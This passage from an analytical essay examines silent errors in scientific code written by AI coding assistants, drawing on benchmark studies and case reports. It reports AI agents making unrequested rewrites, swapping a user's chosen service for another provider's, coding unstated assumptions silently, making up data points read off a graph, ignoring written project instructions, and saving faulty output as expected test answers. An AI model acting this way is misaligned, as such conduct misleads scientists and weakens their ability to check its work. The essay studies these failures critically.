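Some scientists now tell their assistants to write code that fails at once when something goes wrong. *Writing scientific code using agents*, a scientist's guide, includes a section called "Fail-Fast, No Fallbacks" for the file of standing instructions that Claude reads. The section requires code to stop with a clear message when an expected condition does not hold. For example, if a program cannot find the model a user named, it should raise an error instead of using the first model available.

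The guide explains the habit differently from Karpathy. Software engineers rightly regard defensive code as good code, because a web server should survive strange inputs. An assistant trained to be helpful to the average programmer writes defensive code for scientists too. This explanation doesn't depend on a flaw in the reward. It also makes the problem look easier to fix, because an assistant that follows the wrong convention can be told which one applies.

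A reward may sustain a habit without having created it. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) examines a related habit, in which agents rerun tests and repeat checks that the task does not need. Runs with this extra checking succeeded as often as the others, so a reward based on the final outcome does not discourage it. In *The Coming Loop*, the programmer Armin Ronacher warns that when an agent works on the same code repeatedly, each pass can add another small defence, and the system becomes less understandable "while appearing more robust".

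### Changes that nobody asked for

A fallback is at least a response to an error. Assistants also change working code unrelated to the request, which makes them more likely to remove a penalty.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured over-editing on 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with tests. They planted one or two small faults in each correct solution, so they knew the smallest possible repair. In half of the problems, that repair changed a single token, meaning one word or symbol of code. They then counted the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the faulty function into the model's version, and divided by the length of the longer function. Subtracting the same figure for the smallest repair gives the excess. For example, if one token in a 100-token function is wrong, the smallest repair scores 0.01. A model that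 replaces 21 tokens scores 0.21, an excess of 0.20.

That example is close to the average of 0.195 over 50 combinations of model and setting. In one case that needed only one line changed, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including code to check the inputs and hide missing values. Its version passed the same five tests. But models can write correct fixes with small edits. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the tests on 91.8% of problems with an excess of 0.070, while GPT-5.5, set to reason at length, passed on 82.3% with an excess of 0.299.

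Zhu and colleagues also had a model classify the 530 most heavily rewritten repairs that still passed the tests. It found broad new checks or fallbacks in 64% of them, a fresh solution to the task in place of a local repair in 63%, and changes to the function's outputs or side effects in 35%. The last category is the closest to silent errors. For example, one function had written a separate record on each line, and the new version gathered the records into a single list. It passed the tests, but any program that read the file line by line could fail or misread the data.

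Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request reduced the average excess to 0.131 and raised the share of problems solved by 2.3 percentage points. But *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports that even when explicitly told to debug minimally, GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking scored below 45% on a measure of how many of their edits were necessary, although they passed more than 76% of unit tests.

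Sometimes the unrequested change replaces something the user chose. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) began when one of the team asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a speech recognition program built on Dragonfly, an open-source tool, and Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's paid service. The team then gave seven models code that used a particular service, along with a task such as debugging it or translating it into Java. In 11,582 of some 571,000 responses (2.0%), the model replaced the service with another provider's without being asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, 3.9%. In a separate test, 87% of participants did not notice the change.

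The replacement rate depended strongly on the task. Debugging and translation, where models often restructure the code, accounted for most of the replacements. The rate was only 0.3% when the task was to add a function or a unit test, which leaves the old code in place. In a sample chosen to contain many replacements, explicitly telling the models to use the original service cut the rate from about 30% to 10%. These models are now old, and the researchers could not inspect the training data to find the cause. Rewarding code that runs could explain why nothing discouraged the replacements, but it does not explain why Google's services were the most frequent ones.

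*LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, describes an error that the reward explains even less well. While moving a block of code from one file to another, an assistant changed a `break` to a `continue`. In Python and many other languages, `break` leaves a loop, while `continue` starts its next round. The change turned a branch that logged an error into an infinite loop, which crashed the system. It gained the assistant nothing and looks like a copying mistake. A reader's comment under the post mentions a suitable remedy from the tool's developer, which is to let the assistant copy and paste code instead of writing it out again.

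This fault was easy to notice, but the reverse change would cause a silent error. Suppose a loop averages 1,000 readings and uses `continue` to skip invalid ones. If an assistant changes `continue` to `break` and the 40th reading is the first invalid one, the program reports the average of only the first 39.

### Models tend to keep code

Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* that models tend to keep code that developers delete, the opposite of what we would expect if training had taught them to strip out inconvenient terms. They compared patches from five models with the developers' own on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects. Even among the 197 tasks that all five models solved, in an average task the models kept 28% to 35% of the lines that the developer had deleted. In 29% of all passing patches, the models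 kept the code the developer had removed and added a condition or bypass around it.

Repairing a program involves finding the fault as well as deleting code, so Ebrahimi and colleagues also built CanItDelete, 200 tasks that require only deletion. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 79% of the tasks, while the weakest of the twelve models completed 18%. In 70% of all failures, the models left in code they should have deleted. Even when GPT-5.6 Sol was given the exact lines to remove, it succeeded on only 80.5% of tasks, and it then failed mostly by deleting too much or by adding code.

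A model with this tendency would be more likely to bypass a penalty by putting `lam * np.eye(p)` behind a condition than by deleting it. A penalty is more likely to disappear in a rewrite, as when `fit_ridge` became a single call to `lstsq`. This also fits the pattern in the service replacements, which were rare wherever the old code was left in place. It is therefore hard to defend the strongest version of the view, that reward drives models to remove terms deliberately.

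The same study supports the weaker version of this view, in which the reward fails to correct omissions. Ebrahimi and colleagues took 34 tasks that involved a lot of deletion and added a check that fails if the unwanted code is still there. Of 136 attempts by four newer models, 86 passed the original tests, and 57 of those also passed the new check. Some of the other 29 may be legitimate repairs of a different kind, but a reward based on the original tests would have treated all 86 alike. Tests can just as easily miss the omission of a necessary term from a calculation.

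A direct test of the view would train the same model twice on the same tasks, with tests that check for the penalty in only one of the runs, and then count omissions on new tasks. No such experiment seems to exist. The closest is by Zhu and colleagues, who trained a small Qwen model with different rewards. The model solved 73.5% of the problems with an excess of 0.189 when rewarded only for correctness, and 78.2% with an excess of 0.050 when the reward also penalised unnecessary edits. Edits were therefore bulkier without the penalty for unnecessary edits, as the weaker version of the view predicts, but the experiment measured the size of edits, not silent errors.

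Training a model out of one fault can also encourage the opposite fault. Ebrahimi and colleagues added 12,821 examples of code deletion to a small model's training data, about 0.7% of the total. With them, the model left behind code it should have deleted in 66.5% of CanItDelete tasks, down from 80.4%, but deleted too much in 16.8%, up from 10.6%.

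## The view that the specification leaves the term open

If the specification leaves the term open, an assistant can write code that correctly implements something the user did not mean. A better reward in training would help only a little, because no model can reliably infer a decision that nobody wrote down.

### Six answers to one request

Suppose a user gives an assistant a table of 20 patients and asks it to "fit a logistic regression" of recovery on treatment. Eight of the ten treated patients recovered, and two of the ten untreated ones did. The odds of recovery are 8 to 2 with treatment and 2 to 8 without it, so treatment multiplies the odds by 16. This multiplier is the odds ratio, and logistic regression estimates it as e^w, where w is the weight on treatment.

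The request does not specify whether to penalise w, how to scale the penalty or how to treat the intercept, so each row of the table is a legitimate reading of it.

| Reading | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Intercept, no penalty | 16.0 |
| No intercept, no penalty (statsmodels default) | 4.0 |
| Intercept, w²/2 added to the summed loss (scikit-learn default) | 3.9 |
| scikit-learn default, after standardising the treatment column | 8.6 |
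| scikit-learn default, but with the intercept penalised too | 3.5 |
| Intercept, w²/2 added to the average loss | 1.2 |

According to the statsmodels documentation, users have to add the intercept themselves. Without one, the model gives every untreated patient a 50% chance of recovery, although only 20% recovered. scikit-learn includes an intercept by default, but one of its solvers, `liblinear`, penalises the intercept along with the weights. More data reduces some of these differences but not others. With 2,000 patients in the same proportions, scikit-learn's default gives an odds ratio of 15.5, while the model without an intercept still gives 4.0.

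In *The default prior for logistic regression coefficients in Scikit-learn* (2019), Andrew Gelman defends libraries that penalise by default, but agrees that default settings should be as clear as possible. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes an agent trained to test hypotheses in R rather than Python, partly because Python's statistics libraries often differ in defaults such as their corrections for degrees of freedom.

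An assistant that writes `LogisticRegression().fit(X, y)` has chosen 3.9, and may not mention that there was a choice. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of whether coding agents ask for clarification, found that the most common failure in single-turn requests was to code the most likely assumption without saying so. For example, an agent asked to "clean up" data might assume this means deleting every row with a missing value. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when asked to answer it.

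### The same reading every time

A user could try to find a choice the specification leaves open by making the same request several times and comparing the programs. Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. The tasks were short programming problems from three standard collections, along with versions that other researchers had made vague, incomplete or contradictory. Each model normally wrote ten programs per task. Richter and Papadakis counted a model as having collapsed onto one reading if all ten programs gave the same output on every test input, and they called the collapse detrimental if none of the ten passed the task's tests.

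One task in the MBPP collection is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote code that returned the largest number every time, but the tests checked for the largest integer. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and a word, the code would return 7.5, while the correct answer under the tests would be 3. Depending on the model, 10% to 16% of the original MBPP tasks ended in a detrimental collapse, compared with 23% to 55% of the deliberately flawed versions.

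Ten identical programs are weak evidence that a model reads a task only one way. If the model chooses another reading with probability ε, the chance that ten programs all miss it is (1 − ε)¹⁰, which is above 5% for any ε below about 26%. Showing with 95% confidence that ε is below 1% takes about 300 identical programs per task. Richter and Papadakis put the cost of generating that many at over $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks, compared with $1.30 for one program per task.

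Some tools ask the user a question only when a model's programs disagree, so they ask nothing when the programs collapse to the same behavior. In a simulation with GPT-4.1-mini, one such tool returned a wrong program without asking anything on 32% of the incomplete MBPP tasks. Its questions raised the share of tasks solved from 33% to 51%, but the model solved 76% with the original descriptions. Part of the problem is that the questions come from differences between the model's programs. If two programs both lack a penalty but treat an empty table differently, the tool will ask about empty tables and not about the penalty.

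The strongest support for the view comes from comparing the original descriptions with the incomplete ones. Removing requirements cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's first-attempt success from 80% to 39%. The other two models lost 43 and 44 percentage points, so the drop hardly depended on which model wrote the code. But the requirements were removed deliberately, so the figures don't measure how often real requests have such gaps. By contrast, vaguer descriptions barely changed the rate of detrimental collapse on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems whose descriptions include example inputs and outputs. The rate was already 18% to 32% on the original tasks, probably because the problems were difficult.

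A gap in the specification can also cause a crash instead of a silent error. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) found that incomplete descriptions cut the share of correct programs written by Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, from 46.8% to 29.4%. The share that ran but gave wrong answers rose only from 31.2% to 33.4%, so most of the extra failures were visible. Contradictory descriptions raised the share that ran but gave wrong answers to 58.1%.

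Repeated runs do disagree in longer analyses, which involve more choices. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), models analysed the same data from the same instructions, which did not specify how to sort the records, treat missing values or decide which records to include. The estimated slopes fell into distinct clusters with different magnitudes and even different signs, although most runs found no statistically significant relationship. Repeating an analysis can therefore warn of gaps in the specification, but agreement between runs is poor evidence that there are none.

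### The missing term in TMAP8

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) reports an omission that an agent copied from a published paper. The researchers work at Idaho National Laboratory on TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel, moves through materials. They asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, to add a validation case, which is a simulation to compare with a real experiment.

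The experiment came from a 2015 paper by Kobayashi and colleagues, who heated neutron-irradiated lithium titanate and measured the tritium that escaped. Irradiation creates defects in the crystal that trap tritium. Heating gradually removes the defects, a process called annihilation. The paper included a mathematical model, so the agent had to extract the equations and turn them into input files, tests and documentation.

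In the corrected version, the concentration of trapped tritium, C_T, follows this equation:

∂C_T/∂t = α_t C_empty C/N − α_r C_T − k C_T

The α_t term adds mobile tritium (C) that falls into empty traps (C_empty). N is the density of sites in the crystal. The α_r term removes tritium that escapes from a trap by itself. The agent left out the k term, which removes tritium whose trap has been annihilated.

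Suppose there are 100 traps, 60 of them hold a tritium atom, and annihilation destroys half of the traps at random. Then 50 traps should remain, about 30 of them holding an atom, and the other 30 or so atoms should be free to move. If we ignore ordinary trapping and escape, the program without the k term still has 60 atoms in the 50 remaining traps, so it calculates the number of empty traps as −10. Bhave and colleagues report that the omission made the simulation overestimate trapped tritium and respond wrongly to the removal of defects.

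Bhave and colleagues found the error through extensive testing and adversarial human review, in which a reviewer actively looks for faults. Automated checks alone had not revealed it. Bhave and colleagues do not explain why the checks missed it, but their account of the workflow and the model suggests three reasons.

The agent generated many of the tests itself, including the "gold" files that store expected output. If an agent saves a faulty program's output as the expected answer, the program will pass the test.

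The comparison with the experiment was also insensitive to the missing term. The simulated and measured release curves were both normalised, so the comparison used only their shapes. Most of the tritium escapes below about 750 kelvin, where nearly all the defects still exist. With the published values, α_r is about 330 times k at 700 kelvin, so dropping k changes the total rate of escape from traps by only 0.3%. Even with the term restored, the simulation initially differed from the experiment by 23.1% on the team's error measure, which is large enough to mask a small fault. In a material whose defects disappear at lower temperatures, the same omission could matter a great deal.

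Tuning could also have hidden the fault. The two loss terms add up to −(α_r + k) C_T, so at any one temperature a slightly larger α_r can compensate for a missing k. The team later adjusted eight parameters to match the experiment, which reduced the error to 9.2%. A good fit after that much adjustment does not show that the equation is complete.

The team handled another gap in the paper better. Kobayashi and colleagues did not clearly state how the number of traps relates to the number of defects, so Bhave and colleagues assumed that the two were equal at the start and wrote the assumption down. The assumption may be wrong, but readers can see and challenge it.

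The TMAP8 case is good evidence that a gap in a paper can become a gap in code. It doesn't show that the gap was the whole cause, since someone who considers where the tritium goes when a trap disappears can work out that a term is missing. The same project also produced an error that didn't come from a gap in the paper. In the other validation case, an agent reading data points off a published graph ignored some points and made others up without expressing any doubt.

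### Reproducing papers without their code

A single case can't show how often papers are to blame. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) covers 48 papers in economics and political science whose results other researchers had already reproduced using the original code. A language model turned each paper into a description of its methods, with the results removed. Agents then received the description, the data and blank copies of the tables, and had to write Python code to fill in the tables. They were not allowed to see the paper or its code, and the team checked their activity for violations.

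The study tested seven combinations of a model and the program that runs it. Depending on the combination, 75% to 91% of the regression coefficients had the same sign as the originals, while always guessing "positive" would have scored 68%. With the best combination, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, over 80% of the coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published value. That margin is generous. If the published coefficient is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10, then 0.31 counts as a match. The figures also exclude coefficients that the agents never produced, about 19% on average.

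For tables that did not match closely, GPT-5.4 compared the agent's code with the original and traced each difference to a source. The largest group of differences came from papers that described their own code incompletely or incorrectly. The next largest came from agents misreading or ignoring the description. Missing data and faults in the extracted descriptions accounted for many of the rest.

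This ranking favours the view, but it depends on judgments that are hard to make. When Kohler and colleagues used two models to identify the source of the same 334 differences, GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% to the agent and Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 44.6% to it. Human annotators confirmed 33 of 49 source labels, rejected 6 and were unsure about 10. On 27 differences that two people checked independently, they agreed on the source only 13 times.

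One paper did not say how its data coded political parties. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrats, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. Another paper reported an F-statistic without saying which kind. Claude Code used a library's standard version, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode reconstructed the more specialised version used in the original code.

The same gap in a paper can cause an error in one agent's code and none in another's. Kohler and colleagues point out that stronger agents have fewer errors attributed to the papers because they more often guess correctly. Effort may also help, since the OpenCode agent made more than twice as many tool calls as the others and read many more files. The view is therefore harder to separate from the claim that better models will remove these errors, because a gap matters less if the agent can work out the answer from the data or the conventions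 of the field.

Kohler and colleagues also tested looser specifications. For ten papers, they replaced the structured description with prose that left out the exact layout of the tables and the specification for each column. Paper grades, on a scale from A to F, fell by about a third of a grade on average, which was within the variation between repeated runs, and the coefficients were about as accurate as before. The sample was small, and the looser prose may have kept the details that mattered most, but the result counts against the claim that missing detail is the main cause of errors.

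A practical response is to look for gaps in the request before writing code. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (Hammad and Nojiri, 2026) presents a module that does this for particle physics. It picks out at most three phrases in a request that could change the resulting program, explains why each is ambiguous and offers two possible rewrites. The limit of three seems sensible because models also flag clear requests. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), only about half of the programming requirements that models flagged as ambiguous were ambiguous.

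### When the penalty was already in the file

The view does not explain why an assistant would remove a penalty from code it has just read. In the `fit_ridge` example, the old function contained the penalty, `lam * np.eye(p)`, and a request to tidy code normally implies that its results should stay the same. The specification was therefore complete, and the assistant failed to follow it.

The view can still apply if the model did not read the code that adds the penalty. Suppose `model.py` computes the misfit and `train.py` adds the penalty. An assistant asked for a faster training script might open only `model.py` and fit the model by minimising the misfit without the penalty. Long sessions create a similar problem. Bhave and colleagues found that agents neglected written project instructions as the conversation grew, and they recommend enforcing essential rules with automatic checks that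 run before anyone can submit a change. More detailed instructions would not have solved that problem, because the agents were neglecting instructions they already had.

The view can also apply if nobody recorded why the term was there. A line such as `A += 0.1 * np.eye(p)` could be a prior on the weights or a makeshift fix for a matrix that was hard to invert. If it was only a fix, switching to `lstsq` makes it unnecessary, and an assistant can reasonably delete it. A comment such as "Gaussian prior on the weights, part of the model" would remove the doubt. Researchers could give assistants the same file with and without that comment and count how often the penalty remains after a rewrite, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

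## The view that these are ordinary errors, which better models are removing

People left terms out of scientific programs long before AI assistants could write them. On the third view, an assistant's omissions are the same kind of error, and better models should already be making fewer of them.

### Silent errors in code written by people

The clearest examples predate today's assistants. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, the simplified interface many people use to work with the deep learning library TensorFlow, and identified 77 reproducible silent bugs. In one case, a user trained a tiny model to 100% accuracy, saved it, immediately reloaded it and got 50%, which is no better than guessing between the two classes. The loss printed beside it was still zero. In a survey of 103 developers, most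 agreed that such bugs do serious harm. The count of 77 can't show how common silent bugs are, because it includes only those that people had noticed, reported and fixed.

The *ReproBridge* audit found 238 contradictions between paper and code, an average of between six and seven per paper. Of these, 41 (17%) were in the objective, a smaller share than in Baumgärtner and Gurevych's collection. Another 41 concerned settings such as the learning rate, which in one case was ten times as large in the code as in the paper.

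The squared distance was one of the contradictions in the objective. If v is the gap between two quantities, the gradient of ‖v‖ has length 1 however large the gap is, while the gradient of ‖v‖² has length 2‖v‖. Squaring the distance therefore changes the gradient's length from 1 to 0.2 for a gap of 0.1, and from 1 to 20 for a gap of 10. Training still reduces the gaps, but it now concentrates on the largest ones.

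The AI agents that made these findings also graded them, marking 73 as highly severe, and no human validated the count. But the agents had to cite an explicit statement in the paper and conflicting behaviour in the code, and they separately counted 44 cases where the code was missing and 11 where the paper specified nothing. The papers come from a 2026 conference, so AI assistants may have written some of the code, which is a bigger problem for using it as a human baseline.

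### Short functions with a full description

SciCode, a benchmark published in 2024, divides research problems in physics, biology and other sciences into steps. A model writes a function for each step, and a numerical test checks the output. By mid-2026 scores had almost stopped rising. The best models solved about 60% of the steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol tied with its predecessor GPT-5.5 at 56%. That looked like strong evidence against the third view.

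Most of the trouble turned out to be in the tests. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, worked through the science of all 65 test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which caused correct solutions to fail. In one problem, two sign conventions were equally valid, but the test accepted only one and the description did not specify which. Another test demanded agreement to one part in 10¹⁵, only a few times the rounding error of a single operation. (Such defects also affect research on AI reviewers. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) warns that some SciCode programs labelled as defective may be correct.)

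In 33 cases the reference answer was wrong. One formula had a wrong sign, so a matrix that should have preserved lengths did not. These were silent errors in the test oracle. Most of the defects that caused correct code to be rejected took specialist knowledge to recognise.

Eight defects made tests too lenient. One test was set to run six steps of an iterative method but started from a symmetric vector, so the method had to break down after four steps and the last two went untested.

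Hu and colleagues corrected the problems, dropped one that had no definite answer, and tested twelve models on both versions. The models solved 45–60% of the steps on the original benchmark and 84–98% on the corrected one. For whole problems, where every step must pass, the range rose from 9–27% to 69–92%.

The corrected scores are the best evidence for the third view. GPT-5.5 failed 14 of the 287 steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed only five. Some of those failures may have been crashes, so five is an upper limit on the newer model's silent errors in that run. But Claude Fable 5, which ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on a general index of ability, failed 30 steps, while the older Opus model failed 22. Most models were run only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

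These scores also depend on a page of expert background that explains the science behind each step. Without it, GPT-5.5 failed 50 steps. Hu and colleagues examined 31 steps that at least two of three leading models got wrong without the background but right with it. Some of these errors were omissions.

One of these problems concerns tiny particles held in place by light. Each particle has a vibration frequency

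Ω = √((k + K)/m)

where k is the stiffness of its optical trap, K is the total stiffness of its links to the other particles and m is its mass. Claude Opus 4.8 left out k, GPT-5.5 left out the shift due to K, and Gemini 3.5 Flash doubled k. With illustrative values of k = 4, K = 0.5 and m = 1, the correct frequency is 2.12, and the three faulty versions give 0.71, 2.00 and 2.92. All of these are possible frequencies, and GPT-5.5's is only 6% too low.

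In another problem, the description gave a non-standard form of an equation, and all three models silently replaced it with the textbook form. Repeating the equation in the background prevented this. Models might likewise replace an unusual penalty with a standard one if a request mentions it only once.

Both cases look like ordinary gaps in knowledge or attention, and the stronger models had fewer of them. Removing the background lowered the scores of the three leading models by 10 to 17 percentage points, and those of two DeepSeek models by 21 to 22. But providing the background removed most of the errors without any change of model, so the result also gives some support to the specification view.

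### Repairs to large scientific programs

Most scientific programming involves existing programs, which are much longer than a SciCode function. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 119 tasks from 98 scientific software projects, with an average of about 80,600 lines of code per task. Many start from real bugs. In one, a genomics program stops counting a database's entries when a second file runs out, so a statistical test uses too small a total.

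Agents can run a set of visible tests while they work. Afterwards, hidden tests check the repair with different data sizes, orderings and boundary conditions. A task counts as solved only if every hidden test passes.

The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solved 47.9% of the tasks, while the weakest, Qwen3.5-397B, solved 14.3%. Both scored 96.64% on the visible tests, so a scientist who had only those tests could not have told which agent was better.

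Xu and colleagues sorted the failures by hand into four patterns:

| Failure pattern | Claude Opus 5 | Qwen3.5-397B | All eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete scientific concept | 24 | 26 | 177 |
| Repaired the symptom, not the cause | 2 | 15 | 98 |
| Repaired one part but not the rest of the system | 21 | 33 | 211 |
| Handled the known case but not related ones | 11 | 28 | 153 |

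Claude Opus 5 had four further failures in which the attempt did not run to completion. In the other 58, the repair itself was faulty. Most of these were probably silent, although a faulty repair can also crash under a hidden test.

The better agent made fewer errors overall, as the third view requires. Repairs that treated only the symptom nearly disappeared, but errors in the scientific concept fell only from 26 to 24. A missing penalty would probably count as a conceptual error if the agent did not understand that the model needed one. But the two agents come from different companies, so the comparison is between a strong and a weak model and gives no direct evidence of change over time.

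Xu and colleagues also removed explanations of the science from 91 tasks while keeping the code and the essential definitions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 of these tasks with the explanations and 33 without them, while DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 21 with them and 15 without. Both differences could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show how much extra explanation helps.

In the 24 August leaderboard, published in a blog post also titled *SWE-bench Science* (2026), Claude Opus 5 was still first with the same score, but GPT-5.6 Sol had 46.2%, up from 40.3% in the paper. No scores seem to be available for models released since then. Claude Fable 5 led on the mathematical sciences tasks in another new benchmark from Terminal-Bench, but solved only 33.3% of them. Benchmark designers deliberately choose hard tasks, so these figures don't measure the error rate for everyday requests.

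### An analysis of patient data

A benchmark score does not show how a silent error affects a study's findings. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent for Clinical Data Analysis*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data from a published study of 7,802 eyes with macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The model did not receive the paper or its code. In nine runs it wrote its own analysis plan from a short description of the outcomes, and in the other nine it received a detailed plan. It completed 17 of the 18 analyses.

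One outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The reference analysis of this outcome included 5,978 eyes. When the model wrote its own plan, all six runs in Claude's chat and coding modes included only 5,794, because a strict inequality in the code excluded the eyes exactly on a boundary. The median time was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every analysis, so a reader could not tell from the main summary that 184 eyes were missing.

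With the detailed plan, seven of the eight analyses that finished had the correct number of eyes, but the model made another error. It repeatedly included the number of injections in the regression, although the plan explicitly excluded it and explained why. In three runs, this lowered the estimated effect of initial vision. Five extra letters at the start raised the rate of reaching the threshold by 43% in the reference analysis, but by 22% to 26% in those runs.

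Another run divided the patients' follow-up into too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows where the reference had 35,949. Concordance, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by outcome, rose from 0.749 to 0.867. As with the ridge regression that lost its penalty, the faulty analysis had the better score. The run also reversed the direction of an effect, and in its written summary the AI described the result as paradoxical without questioning the code.

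The published analysis also had faults. Its code did not account for the correlation between measurements from the same patient, and it included variables that violated an assumption of the regression. The model did not check that assumption in any of its original runs either, but it ran diagnostic checks in 17 of 18 cases when Wu and colleagues explicitly asked for them.

Much of this fits the third view, since a human analyst could easily make any of these mistakes. The repetition is less like human error, because six people working separately would probably not all choose the same wrong inequality. The study tested only one model, so it provides no evidence about whether the errors are becoming rarer.

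### Fewer crashes can leave a larger share of silent errors

As models learn to avoid crashes, some programs that would have crashed will instead be correct, and others will run but silently give wrong answers.

In *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?*, Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026) tested five models on five kinds of problem in quantum computing. Their system ran each program and compared its answer with a trusted conventional solver's. If the program failed, the system showed the model what had happened and let it try again, up to ten times. They concluded that, as models become more capable, failures shift from code that does not run to code that computes the wrong number.

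They report the failures for each problem and the percentage that were numerical errors. Multiplying the two and adding up the problems gives approximate totals:

| Model | Failed attempts | Ran but gave a wrong answer | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,562 | 557 | 36% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 2,592 | 1,084 | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,794 | 519 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2,983 | 133 | 4% |
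| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 3,019 | 679 | 22% |

GPT-5.2 was the most successful model. It had about half as many failures as DeepSeek-V3.2 but four times as many silent ones. DeepSeek's low silent count isn't evidence of careful physics, because the model often mixed explanations into its code, which kept the program from running at all. Qwen3-Coder-480B had the most silent errors despite having fewer failures than three of the other models, so silent errors did not rise steadily as total failures fell.

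The same shift had different results on two of the problems. The first was to calculate the energy of a hydrogen molecule. Qwen3-Coder-480B failed 712 times, 621 of them silently, and GPT-5.2 failed 43 times, 39 of them silently. The silent share of failures rose from 87% to 91%, while the number of silent errors fell by 94%.

On the second problem, simulating a simple particle physics model over time, GPT-5.2 produced about twice as many silent errors as Qwen3-Coder-480B (478 compared with 244), although it had fewer failures in total.

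Users most need to know how often a program that executes is wrong. Baresi and colleagues gave each model 80 runs per problem and ended each run at the first correct program, so a model could write at most 80 correct programs per problem. That limit implies that, among programs that executed for the hydrogen molecule, about a third of GPT-5.2's were wrong, compared with at least 89% of Qwen3-Coder-480B's. For the particle simulation, at least 86% of GPT-5.2's and 81% of Qwen's were wrong. GPT-5.2 wrote many more programs that executed on the particle simulation, but there is no sign that their answers were more trustworthy.

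These figures count every attempt, including several from the same run, and checks against the trusted solver repeatedly led the models to try again. A scientist without such a solver might have accepted the first number. The models came from different companies and were released within about six months of each other, so the study compares models of different ability rather than successive generations.

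Silent errors can make up a growing share of failures even as their number falls, so a rising share is compatible with the third view. Suppose an older model writes 100 programs, of which 40 crash, 10 are silently wrong and 50 are correct. A newer model also writes 100, of which 4 crash, 6 are silently wrong and 90 are correct. The silent share of failures has tripled, from 20% to 60%, but the number of silent errors has fallen from 10 to 6, and the chance that a program that runs without crashing is wrong has fallen from 17% to 6%.

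A lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong results in science. Suppose a newer model reduces silent errors from 10 to 6 per 100 programs, but is so convenient that a scientist asks it for 200 programs instead of 100. The number of silent errors then rises from 10 to 12.

### Measuring whether silent errors are becoming rarer

*ReproBridge* comes closest to measuring this directly. In it, several Claude models tried to reproduce the same 1,029 published results. An AI auditor then looked for results that matched the published number but came from an invalid procedure, such as computing the wrong statistic. Working from the researchers' original code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 63 such results, Claude Sonnet 5 had 51 and Claude Opus 5 had 43. A second, more lenient auditor counted 41, 4 and 0, which ranks the models in the same order. Better documentation and repaired code reduced the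 first auditor's counts to 23, 0 and 10.

This gives the third view some support, although the counts also include copied results and other shortcuts, and leave out silent errors that produced a number far from the published one. In one such case, Claude Sonnet 5 reported 60 instead of 15 because it added up four distances where the paper's figure was an average, and only the published value exposed the mistake.

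A better measurement would give the same requests to successive models from one developer and count three outcomes per 100 requests: correct, visibly failed and silently wrong. It should judge only the agent's final program, since drafts that the agent corrects do no harm. For the ridge example, a hidden test could check that the weights match the penalised solution. Half of the requests could state the penalty and half could leave the model to infer it from the existing code, which would show whether newer models improve on both kinds of request.

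The tests would need careful checking, as SciCode's history shows. To detect a fall in the silent error rate from 4% to 2% at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, researchers would also need about 1,100 separate requests per model, many more than the 119 tasks in SWE-bench Science.

Testing the claim that these errors are ordinary would require comparing the assistant's programs with programs that scientists wrote for some of the same requests without an assistant. None of these studies made that comparison.

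A fixed set of requests also misses changes in how people use the models. Scientists give harder work to better assistants, so the error rate on old tasks can fall while the rate in actual use stays the same. To measure the rate in actual use, experts would have to take a random sample of AI-written programs behind real results and recalculate each result independently. Repeating this every year, and estimating how many such programs scientists use, would show whether the total number of silent errors is falling.

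## Whether human readers notice a missing term

A missing term does little harm if someone reading the code restores it before anyone relies on the result. The available experiments suggest that readers often fail to do this, even when looking for errors.

### Why a missing term is hard to see

People reading code mostly check whether each line is correct. The one line left in the shortened `fit_ridge` passes that check, so a reader can find the fault only by knowing what ridge regression needs and checking that each part is there. Someone who used an assistant because they didn't know the method can't do that.

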